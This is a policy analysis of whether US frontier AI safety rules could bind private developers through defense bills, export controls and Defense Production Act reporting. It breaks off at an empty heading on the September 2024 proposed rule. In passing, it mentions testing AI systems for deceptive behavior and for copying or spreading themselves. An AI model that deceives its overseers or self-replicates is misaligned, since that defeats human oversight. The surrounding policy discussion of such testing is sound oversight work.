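# Can US frontier AI safety rules reach private developers through defense, intelligence and other national-security laws?

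## Defense and intelligence bills and the ways they bind a company

The United States has no general federal statute on the safety of frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time. Members of Congress have introduced bills to create one. Congress seldom passes general laws on AI, but it passes a defense bill almost every year. Some lawmakers and advocates have therefore framed rules for frontier developers, the companies that train these models, as national-security measures. They try to attach the rules to the annual defense and intelligence bills, or they turn to existing export-control and defense-production statutes. Whether such a rule reaches a private company depends first on its wording, and then on which members of Congress have to agree to it.

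### The annual bills

The National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) authorizes spending by the Department of Defense, the Department of Energy's nuclear weapons programs and some smaller defense activities, and it sets policy for all of them. The money itself comes from separate appropriations acts. Fiscal 2025 was the 64th consecutive year with an enacted authorization, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025). Congress passed the fiscal 2026 act in December 2025, and it is 1,259 pages long by Lawfare's count.

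The Intelligence Authorization Act (IAA) is the equivalent bill for the intelligence agencies, and Congress often enacts it as part of the defense bill. In September 2024, for example, senators included that year's intelligence bill in a package of 93 amendments to the Senate's defense bill. The intelligence bill contained a proposal for an AI Security Center at the National Security Agency, according to Axios' *The tech provisions in the Senate NDAA amendment package* (2024).

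Habit is much of the reason the defense bill passes so reliably. The president sends a budget request in February, and the House and Senate Armed Services Committees hold hearings and then markups (meetings to amend a bill and vote on it). Congress aims to finish by October 1 because many of the powers in the previous year's act lapse when the fiscal year ends. The bill has usually had support from both parties. Thornberry (2021), a former chairman of the House committee, describes public markups of twelve to twenty hours that end in an overwhelming vote for the bill. The fiscal 2027 bill has had more difficulty. The House approved it by only 219 to 206 in July 2026, and a Senate vote to begin debate failed that month, 50 to 46, as MeriTalk reported. Negotiators were nonetheless close to releasing a final text in early December.

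A companion Congressional Research Service *Defense Primer* (2025) on the bill's structure explains that other committees' legislation is often attached to the defense bill, sometimes as whole extra divisions, partly because Congress enacts the bill so consistently. A provision on another subject, attached to a bill that the provision's sponsors expect to pass, is called a rider.

### Arguments for and against a rider

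Senator Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, expected AI law to arrive committee by committee through such bills. "I don't see a megabill coming in on AI," he said in July 2024, according to Axios' *What's inside the Senate NDAA for tech* (2024). None had come by early December 2026.

The Institute for Law & AI, a research group, makes the fuller case in *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026), which calls the defense bill one of Congress's most powerful tools for AI policy and predicts that few other bills will move in an election year. Its precedents include the Nunn-Lugar program, which helped to secure and dismantle weapons of mass destruction in the former Soviet Union and began as a proposed amendment to a defense bill. The fiscal 2019 act barred the government from using equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE, and the fiscal 2026 act bans certain foreign AI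 products such as DeepSeek. These precedents show that the bill can carry ambitious policy, but they are weaker evidence that it can bind frontier developers, because each directs the government's own programs or purchases.

Advocates can also argue that frontier AI safety belongs in defense and intelligence bills. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, describes how Trump administration officials who had spent months dismissing national-security risks from AI began to take them seriously after April 2026, when the AI company Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unprecedented cyberattack abilities. Bullock, however, wants Congress to repair and pass a stand-alone frontier AI bill, the Great American AI Act. He considers its sweeping displacement of state law its main defect.

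Democratic Senators Tammy Baldwin of Wisconsin and Mark Kelly of Arizona have objected to making AI policy through must-pass bills. Baldwin told Courier Newsroom that there "would certainly be more appropriate vehicles," and Kelly agreed that Congress has better ways to write AI rules. They were discussing a proposal to block state AI laws, which President Trump and House Republican leaders wanted in the fiscal 2026 bill, but their objection applies equally to a safety rule. Trump defended the block partly as a matter of competition with China, so national-security arguments can also be used to remove safety rules.

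Much of the disagreement over riders depends on whether Congress would otherwise pass a stand-alone law. If it would, a rider sacrifices hearings and open amendment for little gain, but if it would not, the realistic alternative is no federal rule. The evidence up to 2026 suggests that it would not, although Democrats won both chambers in the November 2026 elections and the new Congress may behave differently.

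### Direct duties, contract conditions and directives

Provisions in these bills affect companies to very different degrees, and the phrase "AI provision in the defense bill" covers all of them.

A direct duty is a legal obligation that applies to a company whether or not it does business with the government. Export controls impose such duties. A chipmaker that needs a license to ship to China needs it even if it has never sold a chip to the Pentagon. A defense bill can also create direct duties, as when Congress enacted the main export-control statute, the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, as part of the fiscal 2019 defense act.

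A contract condition binds a company only because it sells to the government or to a government contractor. In section 1513 of the fiscal 2026 act, for example, Congress ordered the Pentagon to develop a framework of physical and cybersecurity practices for AI systems, and then to amend its purchasing regulations, "or take other similar action", so that contractors who develop, deploy, store or host AI have to follow those practices. The statute itself binds only the Pentagon, which then binds companies through the regulation and their contracts. The Pentagon also chooses much of the content, since Congress told it to weigh the security benefits against the drawbacks of slowing AI development. *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* (Field 2026) lists a similar proposal, section 1637, which would change the purchasing rules to stop contractors from training commercial models on government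 data.

A directive orders a government department to study, report, test or build something, and places no obligation on companies. Basumallik and colleagues count nearly two dozen AI provisions in the fiscal 2026 act, and most of those they examine are directives. Section 1535, for instance, orders the Pentagon to form a steering committee on advanced AI, and section 1533 orders it to assess the AI models it uses. Congress gave the intelligence agencies similar orders. According to Tech Policy Press' *The Good, Bad, and Really Weird AI Provisions*, section 6603 requires them to develop testing standards for widely available models such as ChatGPT. The section places no obligation on OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT.

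Directives can still matter to developers, because a Pentagon assessment standard may in time become a condition of sale. The department would have to decide that separately, and the directive does not guarantee that it will. Apollo Research (2025), a group that tests AI systems for deceptive behavior, welcomed section 1533 as close to one of its policy priorities.

### What a threshold of 10^26 operations measures

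A bill meant to bind frontier developers has to define them. US bills often do so by the amount of computation used to train a model, and often set the threshold at 10^26 operations. These operations are the additions and multiplications that adjust the model's internal numbers, and a developer can count them. If a company ran 25,000 chips that each sustained 4 × 10^14 operations a second, together they would perform 10^19 operations a second and reach the threshold in about 116 days.

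A computation threshold lets a company work out before training starts whether a rule will cover the model, and an inspector can check the claim against the hardware and the running time. Nobody has to agree first on what the model can do. But computation tracks ability only loosely. Better training methods extract more ability from the same number of operations, and a developer can train a strong smaller model on the outputs of a larger one, so a figure fixed in statute becomes outdated. Basumallik and colleagues raise the concern that technical standards in legislation generally may go out of date quickly and then prove hard to adjust. Congress can let an agency revise the figure, but the agency then decides which companies the law covers.

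Section 1533 of the fiscal 2026 act instead selects AI systems by number of users. It requires assessments of systems with at least 500 users a year within the Pentagon and leaves out those still in research and testing. That may suit an inventory of office software, but it could miss a very powerful system that only a few people are allowed to use, as Basumallik and colleagues observe.

### Committee jurisdiction

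House Rule X and Senate Rule XXV divide subjects among committees, and the committee in charge of a subject is called its committee of jurisdiction. Both rules give the Armed Services Committees the common defense and the Department of Defense, but not commerce in general. The list for House Armed Services in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Constitution, Jefferson's Manual, and the Rules of the House of Representatives* includes scientific research only "in support of the armed services". The U.S. Senate's *Standing Rules of the Senate* assign interstate commerce, technology policy and standards to the Commerce Committee, and export controls and defense production to the Banking Committee. The House divides these subjects differently.

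| Subject | Senate committee | House committee |
|---|---|---|
| Defense | Armed Services | Armed Services |
| Interstate commerce | Commerce, Science, and Transportation | Energy and Commerce |
| Technical standards | Commerce, Science, and Transportation | Science, Space, and Technology |
| Export controls | Banking, Housing, and Urban Affairs | Foreign Affairs |
| Defense production | Banking, Housing, and Urban Affairs | Financial Services |
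| Antitrust | Judiciary | Judiciary |

Intelligence has its own select committee in each chamber. The House Armed Services Committee lists "technology transfer and export controls" in its internal rules, but those rules only determine which matters stay with the full committee instead of going to a subcommittee, so they do not reduce the Foreign Affairs Committee's jurisdiction.

The Speaker of the House refers each bill to committee and since 1975 has been able to send one bill to several committees. A defense bill that covers many other committees' subjects could therefore spend months moving through those committees. To prevent this, House Armed Services typically requires any member who offers an amendment on another committee's subject to bring a letter in which that committee's chair waives the right to review it. The Congressional Research Service notes that the same requirement applies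 to text in the chairman's draft. Armed Services usually prints the letters in its report.

A chair may refuse such a letter for reasons unrelated to the merits, such as protecting the committee's jurisdiction. Under House precedents, a mistaken referral that nobody corrects can in effect confer jurisdiction, so a chair who doesn't object may weaken the committee's own claim. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes a Semafor report that, after the November 2026 elections, some incoming committee leaders lobbied against a special House panel on AI to protect their own jurisdictions.

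### Germaneness

A second set of rules requires an amendment to concern the same subject as the bill it amends, a requirement called germaneness. The House has had such a rule since 1789. Its present form, clause 7 of Rule XVI, excludes any proposition on a "subject different from that under consideration". According to the U.S. House of Representatives' *Germaneness of Amendments*, the rule is meant to spare members from voting on matters they could not have anticipated. House precedents treat committee jurisdiction as one of the tests, so an amendment that belongs to Energy and Commerce is less likely to be found germane to a bill from Armed Services.

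The House enforces its germaneness rule only if a member raises a point of order, the formal objection that a proposal breaks the rules. If nobody does, the amendment stands. The House also waives the rule in advance. Before a major bill reaches the floor, the Rules Committee writes a special rule that sets the terms of debate, and the House adopts it by majority vote. A special rule can protect a nongermane amendment from objection or write it directly into the bill, as the U.S. House of Representatives' *House Practice* explains. The House uses structured rules for the defense bill. Under a structured rule, members can offer only the amendments that the Rules Committee has listed, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Offering an Amendment on the House Floor Under a Structured Rule*. House leaders can therefore set aside the germaneness rule whenever they have a majority for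 doing so.

The Senate has no general germaneness rule, according to the U.S. Senate's *Germaneness of Amendments* (1992). The requirement applies mainly after cloture, the vote by which three-fifths of the Senate, typically 60 senators, limits further debate. Rule XXII then excludes amendments that are not germane, but it doesn't define "germane," as the R Street Institute's *Defining germaneness* discusses. The presiding officer decides whether an amendment is germane, and any senator can appeal to the full Senate, which can overturn the ruling by majority vote. Senators can also waive the requirement, or impose it on a particular bill, by unanimous consent. A senator with an unrelated AI amendment does best to get it adopted before cloture, often through a package that the bill's managers have negotiated.

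House members have one further chance to object if the Senate adds a provision that would have been out of order in the House and it stays in the final compromise. A member may then raise a point of order against the provision and demand a separate vote, according to the U.S. House of Representatives' *Deschler-Brown Precedents*. A special rule can waive this protection too.

### One testing rule in three drafts

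A member of Congress who wants government experts to test frontier models for dangerous abilities could write such a rule for the defense bill in three ways.

A provision reading "Developers of models above 10^26 operations shall submit them for testing" would directly bind every company that crosses the threshold, including one that sells only to consumers. Senate Commerce and House Energy and Commerce would have the obvious claims to jurisdiction. If the tester were the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body that tests models by agreement with developers, House Science could claim the provision too. An exemption that let rival companies coordinate their testing without antitrust liability would bring in the Judiciary Committees. The Armed Services Committees could argue that tests for weapons-related abilities serve the common defense, but the same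 reasoning would let them claim almost any dangerous commercial product.

In the House, this draft would need waiver letters in committee and probably a special rule on the floor. In the Senate, it would be vulnerable after cloture. Companies would object to the cost, the delay and the exposure of trade secrets, and members would ask whether the duty displaces state law. The draft is also incomplete because it names no tester and no penalty. Redrafting it as an export license would move it to Senate Banking and House Foreign Affairs. Redrafting it as a reporting duty under the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law on directing industry for national defense, would move it to Senate Banking and House Financial Services. Either version would still need committee consent, but from a different set of committees.

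A defense bill could include the sentence "The Secretary shall require contractors to submit models above 10^26 operations for testing." The Secretary of Defense would make this a contract condition for companies that sell to the Pentagon, and the Pentagon would enforce it by refusing or ending a contract. The Armed Services committees in both chambers would have a secure claim to jurisdiction, and a germaneness objection would be weak because the sentence concerns defense purchasing. If the drafter extended it to every federal agency, the committees that oversee government operations could claim a share of jurisdiction.

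Most objections to this draft concern its reach. A developer can avoid the test by giving up Pentagon contracts. A contractor may also build its product on another company's model, and that company has no obligation unless the contract requires the contractor to pass the condition on to it. The Pentagon itself may resist, because every condition narrows its choice of suppliers.

The directive "The Secretary shall brief the committees on the testing of models above 10^26 operations" binds only the Secretary. The Armed Services Committees can handle it alone, or perhaps with the intelligence committees if the briefing covers classified work, and it raises no serious germaneness question. The usual complaint is about paperwork, and one of the fiscal 2027 proposals that Field lists would eliminate roughly 40 reporting requirements. The member may not need a statute, because the Armed Services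 Committees can put such an instruction in the report that accompanies their bill. Report language has no legal force, but the Congressional Research Service says agency officials generally treat it as a mandate. A developer can still decline to be tested, which would leave the Secretary with less to report.

Drafts that are easier to pass require less of companies. A sponsor who cannot pass a direct duty on companies may accept a briefing requirement as a first step, and can describe either one in a press release as action on frontier AI.

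### The closed negotiation

The House and Senate must pass identical text, which a small group negotiates largely in private after the Senate Armed Services Committee has done most of its markup in closed session. The chambers may appoint a formal conference committee, drawn mainly from the two Armed Services Committees, or exchange amendments on a bill. For fiscal 2025 they exchanged amendments and enacted the result through a different bill, H.R. 5009, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2025 NDAA* (2025). Members can debate a conference report but cannot amend it, so a member who dislikes one rider must either accept it or vote against the whole defense bill. The negotiators normally list the provisions they drop in an explanatory statement, under the heading "Legislative Provisions Not Adopted", and outsiders may learn only then that a proposal has failed.

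The committees of jurisdiction have the most control at this stage. When House Republican leaders pressed for the block on state AI laws in late 2025, Mike Rogers, the Alabama Republican who chaired House Armed Services, told Politico that he would oppose it. He said the practice was to add such items "when the four corners of the committees of jurisdiction agree to it", as quoted in the Washington Examiner's *AI regulation ban eludes White House despite defense bill push*. The four corners are the chair and the senior minority member of the responsible committee in each chamber. Leaders could override this custom, but negotiators followed much the same course a year later. Three bills restricting chip sales to China needed the approval of Tim Scott, the chairman of Senate Banking, before they could enter the fiscal 2027 text. He was the last lawmaker whose consent they needed, according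 to people interviewed for Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*.

By that custom, the hypothetical duty on every developer needs agreement from at least four people outside the Armed Services Committees, the leaders of Senate Commerce and House Energy and Commerce. An antitrust exemption would add four more from the Judiciary Committees. The contract condition and the briefing need none of these approvals. Adding a measure to the defense bill gives its sponsor a scheduled vote on a bill likely to become law, but the committees that could have stopped the measure as a stand-alone bill keep most of their power to block it.

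## The 2018 export-control and investment-screening reforms

The fiscal 2019 defense act, which became law on August 13, 2018, is the strongest precedent for a defense bill that binds private companies in general. Its Title XVII contains two statutes that impose direct duties on companies and cover subjects outside the Armed Services Committees' jurisdiction. The Foreign Investment Risk Review Modernization Act (FIRRMA) widened the government's power to review foreign investment in American businesses. The Export Control Reform Act (ECRA) gave the Commerce Department permanent authority over exports of "dual-use" technology, which has both civilian and military applications.

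### What FIRRMA requires of a company

The Treasury chairs the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of federal agencies that examines foreign purchases of American businesses for threats to national security. In 1988 Congress amended the Defense Production Act to let the president suspend or prohibit these purchases, and the president delegated that authority to CFIUS.

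The House Financial Services Committee's *Foreign Investment Risk Review Modernization Act of 2018* (2018), a report on the committee's draft of FIRRMA, describes the older process, in which companies notified CFIUS of a deal voluntarily. The agencies took 30 days to review it and could spend another 45 on an investigation, after which the president could block the deal. Most deals went through, some after the companies accepted conditions such as selling off a division.

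CFIUS could act only where a foreign buyer might gain control of the business. A foreign fund with a small stake could gain a say in how a company used its technology without any review. The House committee's draft extended CFIUS's authority to these smaller investments if the investor came from a "country of special concern" (then including China, Russia, Venezuela and Iran) and gained influence over the company's critical technologies or Americans' sensitive personal data. A separate provision covered purchases of land near military bases and at ports.

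The draft also required the parties to a deal to send CFIUS a declaration of no more than about five pages if the deal would release critical technology to an investor in which a foreign government held a substantial interest. CFIUS would then have 15 days to clear the deal, ask for a full notice or open its own review, and could penalize parties that failed to file. The enacted law kept the wider review and the mandatory filings but did not limit the wider review to a list of countries.

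Suppose an AI company that sells only to consumers offers a foreign fund a minority stake and a board seat. Before 2018, CFIUS could review such a deal only if the fund might gain control. Under FIRRMA, it can also review the deal if the company works on a critical technology. The parties must file before closing if the fund's stake is large enough and a foreign government owns enough of the fund.

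### What ECRA requires of a company

Congress passed the first comprehensive peacetime export controls in 1949. The Export Administration Act of 1979 lapsed for the last time in 2001, and presidents then kept the controls in force by declaring a national emergency under a separate law on emergency economic powers (Fergusson, Kerr and Casey 2021, *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Act*, Congressional Research Service). The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA) repealed the 1979 act and has no expiration date.

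Under ECRA, Commerce maintains lists of controlled items and of foreign persons and uses that it considers a threat. A company must get a license before sending a controlled item to a restricted destination or buyer. In 2019, only 0.4 percent of US exports by value, about $6.3 billion, required a license. Commerce reviewed 32,993 applications for physical goods that year, approving about 85 percent, denying about 1 percent and returning most of the rest without action. Fergusson and colleagues caution that the denial rate may be low partly because some exporters expected a refusal and did not apply.

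The penalties for export-control violations can be much heavier than the loss of a contract. Commerce can impose a civil penalty of $300,000 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. A criminal conviction can bring a fine of up to $1 million and up to 20 years in prison. Commerce's investigators can issue subpoenas, inspect records, make arrests and work undercover.

The licensing duty also covers some conduct inside the United States. A company that releases controlled technology to a foreign national there makes a "deemed export," which may need a license. Commerce relied on export rules issued under ECRA when it restricted two of Anthropic's AI models in June 2026 (Reddie 2026, *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*).

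Section 1758 of the act, now 50 U.S.C. 4817, orders the president to have Commerce, the Pentagon and several other departments search continually for "emerging and foundational technologies" that are essential to national security and not yet on the control lists. Commerce must then control them. At a minimum, it must require a license for exports to any country under a US embargo, including China, which is under a US arms embargo. The agencies must give the public notice and a chance to comment, as the law firm Crowell & Moring noted in *Plugging the Gaps on Transfers of U.S. Sensitive Emerging Technology* (2018).

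Section 1758 also connects the two statutes, because any technology Commerce controls under it counts as "critical" for CFIUS. A single decision by Commerce can therefore require a company to get export licenses and expose its foreign investors to review. AI was part of the argument from the beginning. In April 2018 Ed Royce, the California Republican who chaired House Foreign Affairs, told his committee that the bill would close gaps through which AI and advanced semiconductors could reach Beijing.

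### The exemption from ordinary rulemaking

Federal agencies normally make rules under the Administrative Procedure Act, which requires public notice and comment and lets affected parties challenge a rule in court. Congress exempted most of ECRA from the act's provisions on notice and comment, hearings and judicial review, with exceptions for certain penalty cases (50 U.S.C. § 4821).

Commerce can impose a new license requirement without publishing a proposal first. A company cannot bring the usual lawsuit claiming that the requirement is arbitrary, although it can still argue that Commerce violated the Constitution. Supporters can point out that a comment period would give a foreign buyer time to stockpile the item. But a mistaken rule may stay in force until Commerce or Congress changes it.

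The 1979 act had a similar exemption, but Congress added that Commerce should, where practicable, propose rules and allow "meaningful opportunity for public comment", according to the U.S. Code's *Administrative procedure and judicial review*. Section 4821 contains no such statement. It does require the president to give Senate Banking and House Foreign Affairs advance notice of any proposed change to the export regulations, with an explanation, so the committees that consented to the statute can monitor its use. Section 1758 has its own comment requirement, so the power Congress designed for new technologies is slower to use than the rest of the act.

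### How Commerce used section 1758

In November 2018 Commerce asked for comments on 14 broad categories of emerging technology, including AI and machine learning, robotics, biotechnology and quantum computing. Industry groups urged it to write any controls narrowly. By late 2019 press reports suggested that it would control particular items rather than whole categories.

The law had produced modest results by June 2021, nearly three years after it passed. Commerce had controlled software that automates the analysis of geospatial images, a type of rigid-walled chamber for growing biological material, and 24 precursor chemicals. It had also proposed a control on software for machines that assemble genetic material. Fergusson and colleagues list six more items that came through the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 42 countries that coordinate export controls, including software for making advanced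 chips. The geospatial software was the closest of these to AI, and none of the controls covered AI models in general. Commerce did not ask for comments on "foundational" technologies until August 2020.

Some members of Congress complained that the delay left CFIUS unable to screen investments properly. Commerce had reasons to be careful, since a control that only the United States applies can shift sales from American companies to foreign suppliers. Bargaining with allies also takes time, and Section 1758 built on an existing Commerce procedure that required the government to work toward having allies adopt the same control within three years, according to the law firm Akin Gump (2018).

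Commerce acted much faster under its older powers. In May 2019 it added Huawei and 68 of its affiliates to the Entity List, a roster of foreign parties that generally cannot receive American goods or technology without a license. The list had 1,644 entries in fiscal 2020. Officials could add a named company without first deciding what counted as an emerging technology. A frontier AI provision that directs an agency to identify dangerous models and then regulate them could be slow because the agency would first have to decide which models qualify, even if the statute makes both steps mandatory.

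### The committees that wrote the text

Drafting of the reforms began with foreign investment. In November 2017 Senators John Cornyn, a Texas Republican, and Dianne Feinstein, a California Democrat, introduced FIRRMA, and a House version appeared the same month. The original bill covered outbound deals as well as foreign purchases. It would have let CFIUS review an American company's contribution of intellectual property and related services to a joint venture abroad.

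Critics objected that export licensing already covered such transfers and that companies would face a redundant second review. In response, Royce and Eliot Engel of New York, the senior Democrat on House Foreign Affairs, introduced the Export Control Reform Act (H.R. 5040) in February 2018, according to the law firm King & Spalding's *Congress Debates Export Control Reform*. Akin Gump likewise traces section 1758 to concerns about a key element of FIRRMA.

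The House Foreign Affairs Committee called H.R. 5040 the "first real push" for permanent controls since the 1979 act lapsed. Crowell & Moring's *America First Moves to Export Controls* (2018) described it as the latest attempt after a series of failed bills and said its prospects depended on the investment reform. The committee approved the bill by unanimous consent on April 17, according to ProPublica's *H.R.5040*, but the full House never voted on it separately.

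On May 22, 2018, two other committees approved versions of FIRRMA. House Financial Services voted 53 to 0 for a bill that also contained a title on export-control reform. Senate Banking, which has jurisdiction over both subjects, voted 25 to 0 for its own version, according to the Office of Senator Mike Crapo's *Banking Committee Advances CFIUS Legislation*. Crapo, the Idaho Republican who chaired the committee, noted in *Crapo Statement at Markup of the "Foreign Investment Risk Review Act"* (2018) that Banking had jurisdiction over CFIUS and had spent nine months on hearings and on meetings with officials and industry.

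Companies obtained several changes in committee. Both committees moved outbound transfers from CFIUS to the export-control system. House Financial Services refused to let CFIUS require filings from whole economic sectors. It also left out the category "critical infrastructure company", which it thought could cover thousands of businesses with little connection to national security.

Lobbying is hard to separate from expert advice here, because former officials made many of the same arguments as the companies. Rod Hunter, a former National Security Council staff member, testified that outbound reviews would create a parallel export-control system and might push research overseas. Former CFIUS officials from administrations of both parties said the extra cases would overwhelm the agencies. Companies accepted the section 1758 process instead of outbound reviews, and Commerce then used it sparingly.

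The administration wanted the investment reform too. Treasury Secretary Steven Mnuchin agreed on terms with Republican lawmakers in mid-July, while negotiators were finishing the defense bill, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Congress to leave Trump's deal with China's ZTE untouched* (2018). Royce pressed for the export-control text in the conference committee, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Royce Highlights Export Control Reforms, Burma Sanctions at NDAA Conference*. He told the other negotiators that it reflected years of his committee's work and had passed the House "via regular order". That was a fair description of the committee stage, but on the House floor members voted on the text as part of a defense bill.

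### The ZTE penalty

The negotiators dropped another provision on technology trade with China. In April 2018 Commerce imposed a seven-year ban on American firms' sales to ZTE, a Chinese telecommunications manufacturer, after finding that it had violated an agreement penalizing it for illegal sales to Iran and North Korea. ZTE, which relied on American parts, shut down its main operations. Trump changed course in May, and in July Commerce lifted the ban after ZTE completed payments on a $1.4 billion penalty.

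Senators Chris Van Hollen (D-MD) and Tom Cotton (R-AR) wrote an amendment to the defense bill to undo the ZTE settlement. It would restore the restrictions if the president lifted them before the bill became law, according to *Van Hollen Announces Bipartisan ZTE Amendment on Defense Bill*, from Van Hollen's office. The Senate managers included it in their package of amendments, and the Senate adopted it despite late lobbying by Commerce Secretary Wilbur Ross, which WHYY's *Senators move to reverse Trump's deal lifting sanctions on China's ZTE* reported, citing the Wall Street Journal.

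The House bill banned only government purchases of ZTE equipment, and the White House strongly opposed the Senate text. On July 19 the negotiators dropped the sales ban, which would have cut ZTE off from its suppliers. The final act adopted the House's softer approach, which stops the Pentagon from buying ZTE products, as Klein reported in *US lawmakers reach deal to scale back ZTE ban*. The act also restricted purchases from Huawei.

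Senator Marco Rubio, a Florida Republican who wanted the sales ban, said Republicans "had to cave on #ZTE" to get the CFIUS reform. A Republican aide gave the Washington Examiner the same account in *Republicans stripped ZTE penalties from defense bill, Chuck Schumer says*, and added that the White House had pressed House Republicans to leave out the penalty. Rubio was on the losing side and the aide was anonymous, so neither is a neutral witness, but the timing supports them. Mnuchin's agreement came two days before the negotiators dropped the ban. The Hill's *Congress won't block Trump's deal to save Chinese telecom giant ZTE* reported that both chambers had passed their versions of the defense bill with veto-proof majorities. Congress could probably have overridden a veto, but Republican leaders chose to avoid the fight.

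### Committee consent and the defense label

FIRRMA, ECRA and the ZTE penalty were all in the same negotiation and all had a national-security justification, so that justification cannot explain why only FIRRMA and ECRA survived. Unlike the ZTE penalty, those two had text that the responsible committees in both chambers had written and approved without a dissenting vote. Royce also sat on House Financial Services, which may have made it easier for the two House committees to divide the subject between them.

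The comparison with the ZTE case is suggestive, but the administration supported the investment reform and opposed the penalty, so presidential support would explain the outcome about as well as committee consent does. The penalty also targeted one company during a trade negotiation, while the two statutes set general rules.

Consent was not enough either, since H.R. 5040 had unanimous committee approval and still died as a separate bill. The defense bill brought it to a vote in both chambers as part of a law the president wanted to sign. Most plausibly, committee leaders decided which text was acceptable, and the defense bill then got that text enacted.

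Consent to the 2018 reforms was easier to obtain than it would be for a rule on frontier developers, for two reasons. First, exporters had been subject to licensing for decades, and much of ECRA put existing duties on a firmer legal basis. The mandatory investment filings were more of a new duty, but the House committee kept them to five pages. Second, both statutes apply to dealings with foreigners, where Congress has long accepted federal control. A duty to test every powerful model before release would be new, and it would apply even to a company with only American customers and investors.

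### Outbound investment in the fiscal 2026 act

The government later adopted a narrower form of the outbound reviews that the committees rejected in 2018. In August 2023 President Biden ordered the Treasury to restrict American investment in Chinese companies working on semiconductors, AI and quantum technology, and the Treasury's rules took effect in January 2025.

Meanwhile, Congress was trying to write a statute, and its first attempt is a better test than the ZTE penalty of whether a measure needs a committee's consent. In July 2023 the Senate voted 91 to 6 to amend its fiscal 2024 defense bill to require investors to notify the Treasury of such deals. Patrick McHenry, the North Carolina Republican who chaired House Financial Services, objected and preferred sanctions on named Chinese companies. After his objection, the final act left the requirement out, despite its national-security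 justification, its place in the defense bill, the Senate vote and the administration's work on a program of its own.

Congress enacted outbound-investment limits two years later, in the fiscal 2026 act. McHenry had left the House by then, and his successor as chairman, French Hill of Arkansas, accepted a compromise. The act amends the Defense Production Act to give the Treasury's program a statutory basis and adds high-performance computing and hypersonic systems to the technologies covered. The provisions directly require American investors to report some deals and stay out of others. An American frontier developer has no duty under them unless it makes such an investment itself.

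As in 2018, Congress wrote into law a system that the executive branch was already running, and it needed the support of the leaders of the finance committees. Lawmakers left other financial measures out of the act, removing a provision on property appraisals and keeping out new rules on credit-card routing, before the Senate passed it 77 to 20, according to ICBA (2025), a trade association of community banks that had lobbied against both measures. The Treasury has until March 2027 to write the new investment regulations.

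## Reporting duties under the Defense Production Act, 2023 to 2025

The 2018 reforms needed new statutes, which the committees in charge of investment and export controls had to agree to. In October 2023 President Biden put a direct duty on frontier developers without a new act of Congress, by ordering the Commerce Department to collect reports from them under the Defense Production Act of 1950. Commerce issued a mandatory survey within three months. President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, the day he returned to office.

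### The Act and its power to demand information

Congress passed the Defense Production Act in response to the Korean War (Neenan and Nicastro, 2023, *The Defense Production Act of 1950*). Some of its seven original titles let the president requisition property and cap wages and prices. In 1953 Congress renewed only three titles, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog. Title I lets the president require companies to accept government contracts and fill them ahead of other orders. Title III provides for loans, subsidies and purchases to expand the production of critical goods. Title VII contains general provisions, including the power to demand information.

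Recent presidents have used the Act well beyond weapons production. The first Trump administration and the Biden administration used it for medical supplies during the COVID-19 pandemic, and Biden later used it to finance munitions and clean energy. Some members of Congress objected to the clean-energy spending, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026). Disagreement over how far "national defense" extends therefore isn't limited to AI.

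Section 705 of the Defense Production Act, now 50 U.S.C. 4555, allows the president "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise" to obtain information from any person, require reports and inspect premises, as necessary or appropriate to administer the Act. In 2003 Congress added that this power includes studies of whether American industry can support the national defense. The Commerce Department uses it to survey industries about their supply chains, finances, research and workforce.

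The U.S. Code's *Investigations; records; reports; subpoenas; right to counsel* requires officials to define the scope and purpose of an inquiry before using this power, and to establish that no government agency already has adequate data. Officials must also keep a company's answers confidential if it asks, unless the president decides that secrecy would harm the national defense.

Anyone who willfully refuses to comply faces a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both. The fine would mean little to a company that can afford to train a frontier model, but prison is a more serious threat to its executives. The government can also get a court order and have the company held in contempt if it ignores the order.

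### What the executive order required

Section 4.2 of Executive Order 14110, printed in the Federal Register (2023), the government's daily journal, gave Commerce 90 days to impose the duty. It applied to companies developing, or showing an intent to develop, potential "dual-use foundation models". These are general-purpose models that could perform well at tasks posing a serious risk to security, such as helping non-experts make biological weapons. A company's reports had to cover:

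- current and planned training runs, and how the company protected them against sophisticated attackers;
- who owned and held the model's weights (the learned numbers that make up a trained model), and how the company secured them;
- the results of red-team tests, in which testers deliberately look for dangerous abilities and flaws, and what the company had done in response.

The order also told the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a Commerce agency, to write guidance on red-team testing. Until it did, companies had to report any tests they had run on whether a model made biological weapons easier to obtain, could find and exploit software flaws, could be used to influence real or virtual events, or could copy or spread itself.

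Biden set temporary thresholds in the order and told Commerce to replace or update them after consulting the State, Defense and Energy Departments and the Director of National Intelligence. Commerce later proposed somewhat different thresholds.

| What triggers a report | Executive order, October 2023 | Proposed rule, September 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Training a general model | More than 10^26 operations | More than 10^26 operations |
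| Training mainly on biological sequence data | More than 10^23 operations | Left to a separate survey |
| Holding a computing cluster | Capacity of 10^20 operations a second, in one data center, with network links over 100 gigabits a second | Capacity above 10^20 operations a second, with network links over 300 gigabits a second |

The threshold for biological models was a thousand times lower, presumably because a model trained on genetic sequences could be dangerous at a much smaller size.

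Owners of computing clusters that met the hardware threshold had to report the clusters' existence, location and total computing power, even if they had no plans to train a model. A cluster that just met the threshold could in theory perform 10^26 operations in under 12 days. The government could thus learn who was able to train a frontier model as well as who was doing so.

Another part of section 4.2 directed Commerce to propose rules requiring American cloud providers to report foreign customers who trained large models. Biden based that part on emergency economic powers, which presidents had also used to keep export controls in force after 2001.

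Commerce issued its mandatory survey on January 26, 2024, 88 days after Biden signed the order. It had moved far more slowly under section 1758 of the export-control act. A survey is much easier to issue than a license requirement, but the thresholds in the order also helped Commerce move quickly.

### The proposed rule of September 2024

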